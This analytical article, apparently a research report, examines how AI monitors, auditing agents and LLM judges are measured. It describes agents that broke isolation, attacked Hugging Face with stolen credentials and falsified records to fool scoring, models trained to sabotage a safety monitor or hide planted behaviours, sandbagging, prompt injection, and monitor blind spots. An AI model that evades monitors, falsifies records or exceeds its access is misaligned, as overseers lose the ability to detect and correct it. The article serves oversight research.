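Tracking a change is easier, because a constant false-positive rate adds nearly the same share of false flags before and after. If the share of bad transcripts rises from 10% to 12%, the flag rate rises from 12.5% to 14%. Dividing the 1.5-point increase by 0.75, which is the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, gives the true increase of 2 points. This works only if both error rates stay the same.

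How much a missed transcript matters also depends on whether the agent misbehaves again. Each new transcript gives the monitor another chance to catch the agent, as with the repeated scans for unapproved agents in the previous section, but that doesn't help if the agent uses a method the monitor can't recognise.

### Reading unflagged transcripts

The most direct way to measure misses is to have people read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. When misbehaviour is rare, they have to read a great many. In the original example, the 949,250 unflagged transcripts include 200 bad ones, or about one in 4,700. Someone who read a random 1,000 of them would have about an 81% chance of finding no bad ones.

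Finding no bad transcripts would also reveal little about the monitor. Up to 0.3% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 2,800, could still be bad. With 800 correct flags, the monitor's sensitivity could be as low as 22%.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty with a more common problem, faults in tests of AI agents. They built LLM judges to find transcripts that reveal these faults, such as an agent finding the answer in a file it wasn't supposed to have, or failing because a tool was broken. They calculated that a usable estimate of the judges' sensitivity would take about 100 verified positives. Finding that many by random sampling would mean reading about 1,000 transcripts if 10% had a fault, and about 100,000 if one in a thousand did.

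To reduce the work, they aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then weighted the results to represent the full set. Oversampling flagged transcripts gave them more positives, but they still had trouble reaching 100, and their sensitivity estimates were very uncertain.

| Fault | Reviewed / scanned | GPT-5.4 sensitivity (95% interval) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 sensitivity (95% interval) |
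|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had access to the answer | 333 / 1,081 | 70% (58 to 84) | 42% (33 to 53) |
| Unclear answer format | 163 / 895 | 25% (13 to 51) | 45% (27 to 70) |
| Task could be passed by guessing | 79 / 256 | 93% (80 to 100) | 44% (29 to 64) |
| Broken tool | 167 / 895 | 74% (42 to 100) | 17% (0 to 46) |

The weighting contributes to the wide intervals, because each miss in the unflagged sample can stand for many others.

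The reviewers could also see the judges' output, so their labels were not blind. If a reviewer overlooked a fault because a judge had not flagged it, the measured sensitivity would be too high. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that the human reviewers may have missed some faults.

An operator can also sample more heavily from transcripts that scored just below the threshold, since these are more likely to contain misses. That works less well for monitors like METR's, which gave few intermediate scores. The transcript with the altered clock scored 0, so it would have been in the largest and least suspicious group.

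### Constructing test cases

When real cases of misbehaviour are scarce, testers can create their own. They know the correct label in advance and can produce hundreds of examples of misbehaviour that nobody has yet seen in practice. METR did this by instructing a model to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Apollo Research describes tests that insert failures, such as exposed passwords or unwanted deletions, into real coding sessions. The evaluation covered 2,904 transcripts. Inserting a failure keeps the rest of the session realistic, but the failure itself may look out of place.

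Pramod and colleagues made most of their roughly 6,200 transcripts by having a language model continue existing attack scenarios. These scenarios include decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, and prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email.

Constructed cases can show what kinds of attack a monitor fails to recognise. Monitors that judged the agent's actions did well on both decomposition attacks, with AUROCs of up to 0.95, and injection attacks, with AUROCs of up to 0.99, but those that judged the text sent to the agent fell to 0.52 on injection, hardly better than chance.

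Testers can also make harmless cases that closely resemble the harmful ones. Pramod and colleagues took decomposition transcripts and changed the ending so that the agent refused to continue. A monitor that flags these refusals is probably reacting to the harmful request, not to what the agent did. A test with only unrelated harmless transcripts would not reveal this.

They also measured when each flag came. In one transcript, an agent decides to send a phishing email at message 25 and mails stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 would count as a success in most tests, but by then the attacker already has the data. Pramod and colleagues count a flag only if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. By that measure, all the monitors did poorly on decomposition attacks, despite the high AUROCs.

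The main weakness of constructed cases is that real misbehaviour may look different. Pramod and colleagues had one model, Gemma 4, complete their transcripts by writing both the agents' messages and the simulated tool results. Monitors might therefore learn Gemma 4's habits instead of general signs of misuse. METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious and that models might hide their intentions better in practice.

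A monitor's measured sensitivity also depends on the mix of cases in the test set. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of crude attacks and 30% of subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 82% if 80% of the test attacks are crude, but only 43% if 80% are subtle. Testers choose the mix when they build the test set, and nobody knows what mix real misbehaviour would have.

An AI company can use constructed cases to measure precisely how sensitive its auditor is to known kinds of misbehaviour, and can review samples of unflagged transcripts to find kinds that nobody thought to test. Mohl and colleagues used constructed faults to develop their judges but left them out of the final test. A company with very little real misbehaviour can't fully follow their example, because it may have too few natural cases for a final test.

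### What GovAI asked companies to report

GovAI's report on offline monitoring found that outsiders could not judge how effective monitoring was overall at Anthropic or OpenAI from what the companies had published. GovAI knew of no other AI company that had published anything about its offline monitoring. Both Anthropic and OpenAI tested their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions.

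Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how often the flagged transcripts got through later filters and reached a person. OpenAI's comparison relied on cases that employees had flagged, and employees may notice only the obvious ones, as discussed in the previous section.

GovAI recommends that companies:

1. Report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
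2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the whole monitoring system sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those attacks that the human reviewers escalate.
4. Report how long it takes to detect an attack.
5. Make synthetic attacks similar to the attacks that a misaligned model might really carry out.

Multiplying the first three figures gives an estimate of how much misbehaviour leads to a response. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' activity, its two monitors together send 72% of attacks to human review, and reviewers escalate 90% of those. The company would respond to about 58% of attacks, even though its first monitor flags 80%. This estimate assumes that attacks are equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity and that synthetic attacks are as easy to detect as real ones.

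Human reviewers can also dismiss real cases, so the calculation should include them. If only one flag in 63 is real, reviewers may come to expect false alarms and give each transcript less attention. Testers can measure this by mixing synthetic attacks into the reviewers' usual work without telling them which transcripts are synthetic.

Outside testers can help make the attacks more realistic. METR (2026) describes a three-week exercise in which a staff member tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, found several new vulnerabilities and produced transcripts containing covert attacks.

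### New information about OpenAI's monitoring

Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, present an outside review of the company's monitoring as it stood on 21 July 2026. They examined its code and monitor settings and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. According to Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*, METR estimated in this review that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through another internal route, the Responses API, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions.

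These separate figures nearly meet GovAI's first recommendation. A monitor with 80% sensitivity would catch at most 60% to 75% of the misbehaviour in the Responses API traffic if misbehaviour were equally common in the part it couldn't access. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all activity by its frontier research models.

After that review, OpenAI described more of its testing in an October account of how it detects misalignment. The account covers tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they are few and include only misbehaviour that somebody has already noticed. Audits of current traffic could find cases that the monitor missed if the auditors also examine unflagged transcripts.

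In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing reports on individual cases of misalignment. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports help outsiders judge whether synthetic attacks resemble real misbehaviour, as GovAI proposes in its fifth recommendation. They can't be used to calculate sensitivity, because they cover only cases OpenAI knows about.

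*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI case report that gives the kind of timing GovAI calls for in its fourth recommendation. An agent had used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another 2.5 hours. A company that reported only its detection time would leave out most of that delay.

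## Testing auditing agents on models with planted behaviours

People can check a monitor's label by reading the transcript, but an auditing agent is harder to check because it reports on a whole model, and nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with a real one. Researchers therefore plant a known behaviour by training a model to do something like flatter every user, and let the agent investigate without telling it which behaviour they chose. A judge then compares the agent's report with the planted behaviour. The share of planted behaviours that the agent finds is its sensitivity.

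Human auditors took this kind of test first. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the objective. Researchers can repeat such a test on an agent often enough to estimate its success rate, because every run can start from the same state, whereas a human team knows the answer after taking the test once.

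### Anthropic's three agents

In July 2025, Anthropic published results for three auditing agents with different tasks.

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden objective from the human exercise | 13% of single runs; 42% when many agents' findings were combined |
| Evaluation builder | Write a test for a behaviour that researchers describe | 88% of runs produced a test that told models with the behaviour from models without it |
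| Red-teamer | Bring out concerning behaviours that nobody has specified | 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. Single runs often failed because the agent fixed on an early hypothesis. Much of the rise to 42% could come from having more attempts. If each run succeeds 13% of the time, four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time. Another agent then had to pick out the correct report. Anthropic used the same model to develop the investigator, so both success rates may be lower on a model the developers had never seen.

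Researchers told the evaluation builder which behaviour to test for, so the 88% is not a detection rate. According to VentureBeat, the test used ten models with five runs each, and the models' behaviours came from a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) rather than from training. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, so rerunning the agent would help little with those.

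The red-teamer relied on people to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. According to reading-group notes by Boyer (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, it made two attempts at each of 255 starting instructions, and the results were filtered to the 60 most concerning conversations. The notes also mention that the agent sometimes uncovered a behaviour through the model's system prompt, which would not be possible if the behaviour came from training. With only ten behaviours, a result of 7 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

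### How AuditBench plants and hides a behaviour

AuditBench is a much larger test, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues made each one by training Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else.

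The team planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents that describe PRISM-4 behaving this way, without any demonstrations.

Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy. The team therefore collected conversations containing these admissions and had another model rewrite the answers to remove them. They then trained each model with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches it to imitate the rewritten answers, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also trains it away from the original admissions. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before KTO and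 about 2% after it.

The 56 models cover 14 behaviours, each trained in four configurations that combine one of two ways of planting the behaviour with one of two ways of hiding it. The investigator, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, writes 25,000 tokens while it works and then narrows its findings to at most ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 decides whether any guess matches the planted behaviour. The investigator ran 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs.

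### Success by tool and by training method

In March, the investigator succeeded in about 37% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in more than 50% with the best tools. Sheshadri and colleagues later found a fault in the KTO training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments, with similar results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
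| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% with a helper model, about 35% without |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's message | 53.2% with a helper model, about 35% without |
| Prefilling: the agent writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% with a helper model, about 35% without |
| Summaries from Petri, an earlier auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

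The helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and gives the investigator the answers. Without the helper, the same three techniques made no difference.

The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models whose behaviours were planted with documents and hidden with SFT, but in only 22.2% on models whose behaviours were planted with conversations and hidden with KTO. On that hardest group, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Interpretability tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowered it by three or four points on models whose behaviours were hidden with KTO.

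An overall average can therefore be far from the success rate on any one group of models. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations. To predict how well the tool would work on its own model, a company would need to know which group that model resembles, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows this for future models.

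The rate also varies by behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. As with repeated scans for unapproved agents, more runs would mostly find the easy behaviours again and would do little to find one whose trigger the agent never tries. The 896 runs behind each figure in the table also make it look more certain than it is, because they involve only 14 behaviours, and another 14 might give quite different rates.

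The team also tuned its tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those 12 in the results. One of the paper's success stories is a model from this group that argued against AI regulation. The investigator detected this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable topics. The team had set the tool's filter partly on that model. In another success, user sampling with a helper revealed the favouritism towards Anthropic staff in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. This is cleaner evidence because the behaviour was not in the tuning group.

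### When a tool finds evidence that the agent doesn't use

Testing a tool without an agent takes far fewer resources. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool on fixed prompts and asked a language model whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the investigator agent. The paper calls this difference the tool-to-agent gap and attributes it to three causes.

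An auditing agent may hardly use a tool it is given. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. The agent did use prefilling, but often started the model's answer with words the model would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also distract investigators. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to follow up on problems the summaries had suggested, such as self-preservation, which investigators without the summaries almost never raised. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and investigators then pursued the false admissions. On the easiest group of models, Petri's summaries lowered success by 5 points and honesty steering by 11.

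Finally, the agent may see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Sparse autoencoders showed activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents reported it as sycophancy.

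Testing a tool on its own is therefore no substitute for testing the whole auditor, just as measuring one monitoring layer's error rate is no substitute for measuring the whole system's. However, the size of the gap may be specific to this investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. It is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help with their tools.

### Ten guesses and no clean models

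The scoring rule is generous because a run counts as a success if just one of up to ten guesses is right. If every run used all ten guesses and each successful list had one correct guess, a success rate of 58% would mean that 5.8% of the guesses were right. Someone reading a list of ten guesses about a real model would have no known answer to check it against, so they would have to investigate all ten.

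Some success could also come from guessing. Suppose an agent never contacted the model and always submitted the same ten common suspicions, including flattery, self-promotion and political bias. If those matched 3 of the 14 behaviours, it would score 21%, close to the 22.2% average on the hardest group. Testers can measure the effect of guessing with little extra work by scoring each report against a behaviour planted in a different model, since any matches would then come from chance or a lenient judge.

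AuditBench can't measure how often an agent falsely accuses a clean model, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. The investigator's instructions state that "there IS a specific quirk" and encourage it to fill its list. An agent with these instructions would presumably accuse a clean model too. Its success rate therefore measures only how often it can name a hidden behaviour when there is one. A company usually also needs to know whether a model has one at all, and testing that requires clean models and an agent that is free to report nothing.

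A guess that AuditBench scores as wrong can still be true of the model. Llama had quirks before the training, and the training can add more. For example, the fault in the KTO data taught some models to continue past their own answer and write the user's reply. The team found this in 20.3% of the investigation transcripts it scanned. An agent that correctly reported this behaviour would have been marked wrong under the scoring rule.

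### A test with benign models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included clean models in a smaller test, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to hide it. For instance, when one version was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, it made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. Two other versions had no sabotage training. An auditing agent tested all five with the settings of a real pre-release audit and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to study the results.

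The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each benign model one below 50%. Coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time. But the agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually scored individual transcripts correctly, but it lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them, many of which showed minor misbehaviour. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

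The choice of clean model affected this result. Both benign versions behaved worse than Anthropic's commercial Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably because of their extra training. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent's scores alone would have separated the saboteurs from the commercial model. The scores would also have separated the benign versions from the commercial model, so an auditor using that comparison would have accused all five. A fair clean model needs the same kind of extra training as the saboteurs, without the harmful behaviour.

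Two benign models are also far too few to estimate a false-accusation rate. Even if the agent accused neither of them, the true rate could still be as high as 78%. To show that the rate is below 5%, testers would need to run the agent on about 60 benign models and get no accusations. Running it 30 times on each of two models would not be a substitute.

### Checking the judge against a person

In AuditBench, a language model decides whether an agent's guess matches the planted behaviour, so its mistakes affect the success rate. Its instructions require a guess that "strongly implies" the planted behaviour and rule out vague ones, but some guesses are still hard to judge. For example, an agent might report that a model flatters researchers when the planted behaviour is to flatter researchers at Anthropic.

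If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of incorrect guesses, independently of one another, it would pass 9.6% of ten-guess lists in which every guess was wrong. Correcting for this alone would lower the 58.0% rate to about 54% and the 22.2% average on the hardest models to about 14%. The lowest scores, which are the most informative about well-hidden behaviour, are therefore the most sensitive to a lenient judge.

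Researchers can measure a judge's mistakes by comparing its verdicts with a person's. Lim and Neo (2026) did this in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, a study of coding agents that do more than their users authorised. An auditing model took over real coding sessions partway through and steered each one into one of three situations. A separate judge for each situation then decided whether the agent had overstepped.

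For each judge, Lim and Neo chose ten sessions: four the judge had flagged, three it had passed and three borderline ones. An annotator labelled them without knowing the judge's decision or which model was being tested, and could answer "can't tell". Lim and Neo then weighted the results to represent all the sessions.

| What the judge looks for | Agreement with the annotator | Precision | Recall |
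|---|---|---|---|
| Using a colleague's credentials | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Getting around a read-only file | 8 of 8, with two "can't tell" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Editing files when the user only asked a question | 7 of 10 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

In all three disagreements, the agent had changed only comments or documentation, and the annotator didn't count this as overstepping. Any edit counts under the judge's written criteria, so Lim and Neo concluded that the annotator had misread the criteria, and they kept the judge's figures.

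That is reasonable as long as readers know the definition. The judge flagged the model Kimi K3 for editing files in response to a question in 31 of 100 sessions. If the precision of 0.55 held for this model, Kimi K3 made changes the annotator considered material in about 17 of those sessions. The human check was useful even though the judge had followed its instructions, because it showed that the instructions covered more than a reader might assume.

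The perfect scores deserve less weight. The credentials judge flagged only 1 to 6 sessions per 100, depending on the model. If it flagged 3 in 100, and 3% of the sessions it passed were real cases, it would miss about half of the real cases, and a sample of ten passed sessions would probably contain none of them. Lim and Neo say their check was meant to catch large errors, not to set a tight limit on small ones.

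The same check would work for AuditBench's judge, even though it compares a guess with a known answer rather than looking for a behaviour in a transcript, as their judges did. An annotator would read a sample of accepted, rejected and borderline lists alongside the planted behaviour, without knowing the judge's decision or which tools the investigator had used. Borderline lists deserve extra attention because the disagreements are likely to be there.

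### Whether planted behaviours resemble real ones

The main objection to these tests is that a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training, and there is evidence for both.

Training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces that ordinary training might not. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. Their best tools seem to benefit from similar traces. Text completion worked best on models trained on documents, which are raw text. User sampling, which asks the model to write a user's message, exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked there, much like those in its training data. A model that had developed the same favouritism gradually, from many sources, might have no such examples to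 reproduce.

Other features make the planted behaviours harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to withstand questioning, whereas a quirk that arises by accident may have no such protection. In the sabotage test, the minor misbehaviour that came with the extra training obscured the evidence the agent needed.

One reply is to vary the training, as AuditBench does, and trust only findings that hold across all the variants. The advantage of the best tools does not meet that standard, because it nearly disappears on the hardest group. Another reply is that failures are informative even if successes are not, which supports using planted behaviours to reject an auditor but not to certify one. For example, an agent that misses two saboteurs that make no effort to hide would be a poor safeguard against one that does.

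Auditing agents have also found behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that its red-teaming agent brought out several behaviours that the company later described in its Claude 4 assessment, including a tendency to drift into spiritual themes in long conversations. These findings show that the agent can detect natural behaviours, but its success rate is unknown because there is no list of what it missed.

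Lim and Neo's study comes closer to a test, because it used commercial models with no planted behaviour. When asked a question, Kimi K3 edited files about twice as often as the next model. This agrees with its developer, Moonshot, which had separately reported that the model was excessively proactive. But Lim and Neo had told the auditing model which situation to create, so the study measured how often a known behaviour occurs, not whether an agent would have discovered it. To test discovery, researchers could choose a model with behaviours that users noticed only after its release, and run auditing agents on that same version without telling them what the users had found.

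## Checking an AI-run investigation that has no answer key

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what an auditing agent should find. After a real incident nobody has that answer key, so people can check only the parts of an agent's report that they can verify in some other way. An investigation published in August 2026 shows how far such checks can go.

In July, OpenAI ran agents through a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have mainly been trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

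### How the investigators worked

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices over three visits, under terms that let the company redact non-public information.

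| Material or resource | Amount |
|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | about 1,300 |
| Message-board entries | about 1.2 million, mostly fragments of files |
| Time on site | six days |
| Model use, at OpenAI's expense | about $400,000 |
| Analysis written by AI | well over 1,000 pages |

Auditing agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. For each of twelve topics, such as deceiving people or tampering with records, they went through every transcript, picked out the most relevant passages and rated their importance. An AI analyst then read the top-rated passages and a random selection of others, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read some of these write-ups and looked up some of the passages. As with layered monitors, a finding dropped at any stage was unlikely to reach the final report.

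*Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the length of the transcripts to roughly 10,000 novels. One person would need about 60,000 hours to read them, assuming 90,000 words a novel and 250 words a minute. Wijk and colleagues say a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

### Tracing messages to transcripts

The investigators' best check compared two separate records of the same events, the message board and the transcripts. If the transcripts were complete, every message on the board should match an action in one of them.

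On the second visit they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files. Fifteen concerned the attack, and an analyst could find the author of only 3 of those 15. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 attack messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a larger set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for contact with the board.

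With the larger set, an analyst traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted them. It found a probable author for 6 more and no author for the last one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity in the main week. They think the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of that activity, because many transcripts have gaps or end early. The 95% interval is about 95% to nearly 100% for the share of messages with a known or probable author, and 86% to 97% for the share traced to an exact action.

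These figures describe messages, not agents. An agent that posted 200 messages was 200 times as likely to appear in the sample as an agent that posted one, and an agent that only read the board could not appear. The sample also leaves out messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, although the analysts' searches suggest there were relatively few.

Checking for completeness changed the findings. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the team learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified records, and that one agent had coordinated much of the work. By then the team had submitted earlier versions of its report to OpenAI.

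The tracing also gives a rare measurement of how well an analyst searched. When OpenAI searched the original 285 transcripts more thoroughly, it traced 6 of the 15 attack messages to their authors. If those 6 included the 3 that the analyst had traced, the analyst missed at least half of the messages it could have traced.

The investigators could also test their timeline. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. OpenAI looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were right to within a few seconds or minutes. In a larger test, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours, and the test is weak evidence of the estimates' accuracy in stretches with few clock readings.

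### What the investigators could not check

The investigators could not check much of the evidence against a second record. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they had no direct access to the company's systems. They could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They saw no agent succeed in deleting messages from the board, but agents had gained administrator rights over its host system by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board.

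The investigators ran out of time for other checks. An analyst labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and concluded that 97 wanted access to the scoring program or information about it. The investigators did not inspect these labels in detail, so the error rate is unknown. They also had little time to read the results of several searches, including the one for large joint projects.

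Some conclusions can hold even when the search behind them is fairly poor. One search looked for agents that considered alerting a person to the misconduct. It returned 10 cases, of which 3 to 6 were real, so its precision was between 30% and 60%. Nobody measured its sensitivity. But if even 5% of the 1,300 agents had considered alerting someone, the search would have missed more than nine in ten of them. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that agents rarely considered it, even though the exact count is uncertain.

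### Mistakes by the AI analysts

The report's notes describe several errors. One analyst left out a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an analyst to look for anything interesting, many of its claims "did not hold up to scrutiny", though it found some real conflicts between agents. A model that sorted messages by purpose could not reliably tell plans to alter records from plans to trick the scoring program, so the investigators merged the two categories.

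Other errors concerned judgement. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the behaviour, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", which was the message board where other agents were planning the attack.

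A charitable reading can be right. In another case, an agent wrote that one way of loading code would look "less suspicious", and an analyst argued that the agent was worried about an automatic filter, not a person. That may be correct, but someone would have to read the surrounding transcript to check, and the investigators used analysts because there was too much for them to read themselves.

Greenblatt describes the analysts' output as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They expect the report still contains other errors.

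The investigators noticed no lying by the analysts, but they aren't confident that they would have detected it. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators also worried that reading so many records of agents helping each other might make an analyst more inclined to collude with those agents.

### When the audited agents falsify the record

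At least 96 of the transcripts (just over 7%) contained results that agents had deliberately falsified. In every case the investigators saw, the falsification was a small and obvious test. The agents' reasoning showed that they hoped to fool the automated scoring program, not people. The true number is probably higher, because the search that found the 96 missed several cases the investigators already knew about. An earlier search for deception had found none of the falsification.

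An auditor that treats transcripts as ground truth can interpret a falsified one correctly and still be wrong about what happened. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad transcripts when the records are accurate, but agents falsify 10% of the bad ones well enough to make them look harmless. The monitor then catches only 72% of real misbehaviour. A test against human labels would still show a catch rate of 80%, because the labellers, working from the same transcripts, would also mark the falsified ones as harmless. This weakness applies to any reference standard built from transcripts alone, including METR's MALT dataset.

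To detect falsification, auditors need records that the audited agents could not alter. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access then. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in a forensic analysis. Investigators could compare a sample of such actions with the transcripts, much as they did with the messages. An action that appears in the victim's logs but not in the agent's transcript would reveal a gap or a falsified entry.

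### Why a second AI opinion adds less than it seems

One way to check an unreliable analyst is to ask a second one. Their agreement is weaker evidence if their errors are correlated, meaning that one is more likely to be wrong when the other is, as with scanners that share a blind spot.

Suppose half of the claims are true, and an analyst judges both true and false claims correctly 80% of the time. A claim the analyst endorses then has an 80% chance of being true. If a second, equally accurate analyst also endorses it, that chance rises to 94% if the two analysts' errors are independent, but only to 85% if their errors have a correlation of 0.56.

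Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. The judges had to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases with known labels. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The paper converts such correlations into an effective number of judges:

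effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation).

The three leading models are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. A panel of ten judges built from five smaller open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes it worth about 3.5 independent judges. The formula describes how much the judges' combined error rate varies by chance, but it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

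Other studies have also found that models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. As judges, models overrated weaker models that shared their mistakes, especially related models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a different kind of automated judge. Some of those shared errors may come from the human labels, since human raters also disagreed and may have followed unwritten conventions.

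### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated this bias from a correct preference for better answers by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 medical questions from doctors, then each ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 2.94 places. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family, by 1.27 places, though that figure includes the judge's own answers. In simulated consultations with patients, the average gap was about 0.6 places.

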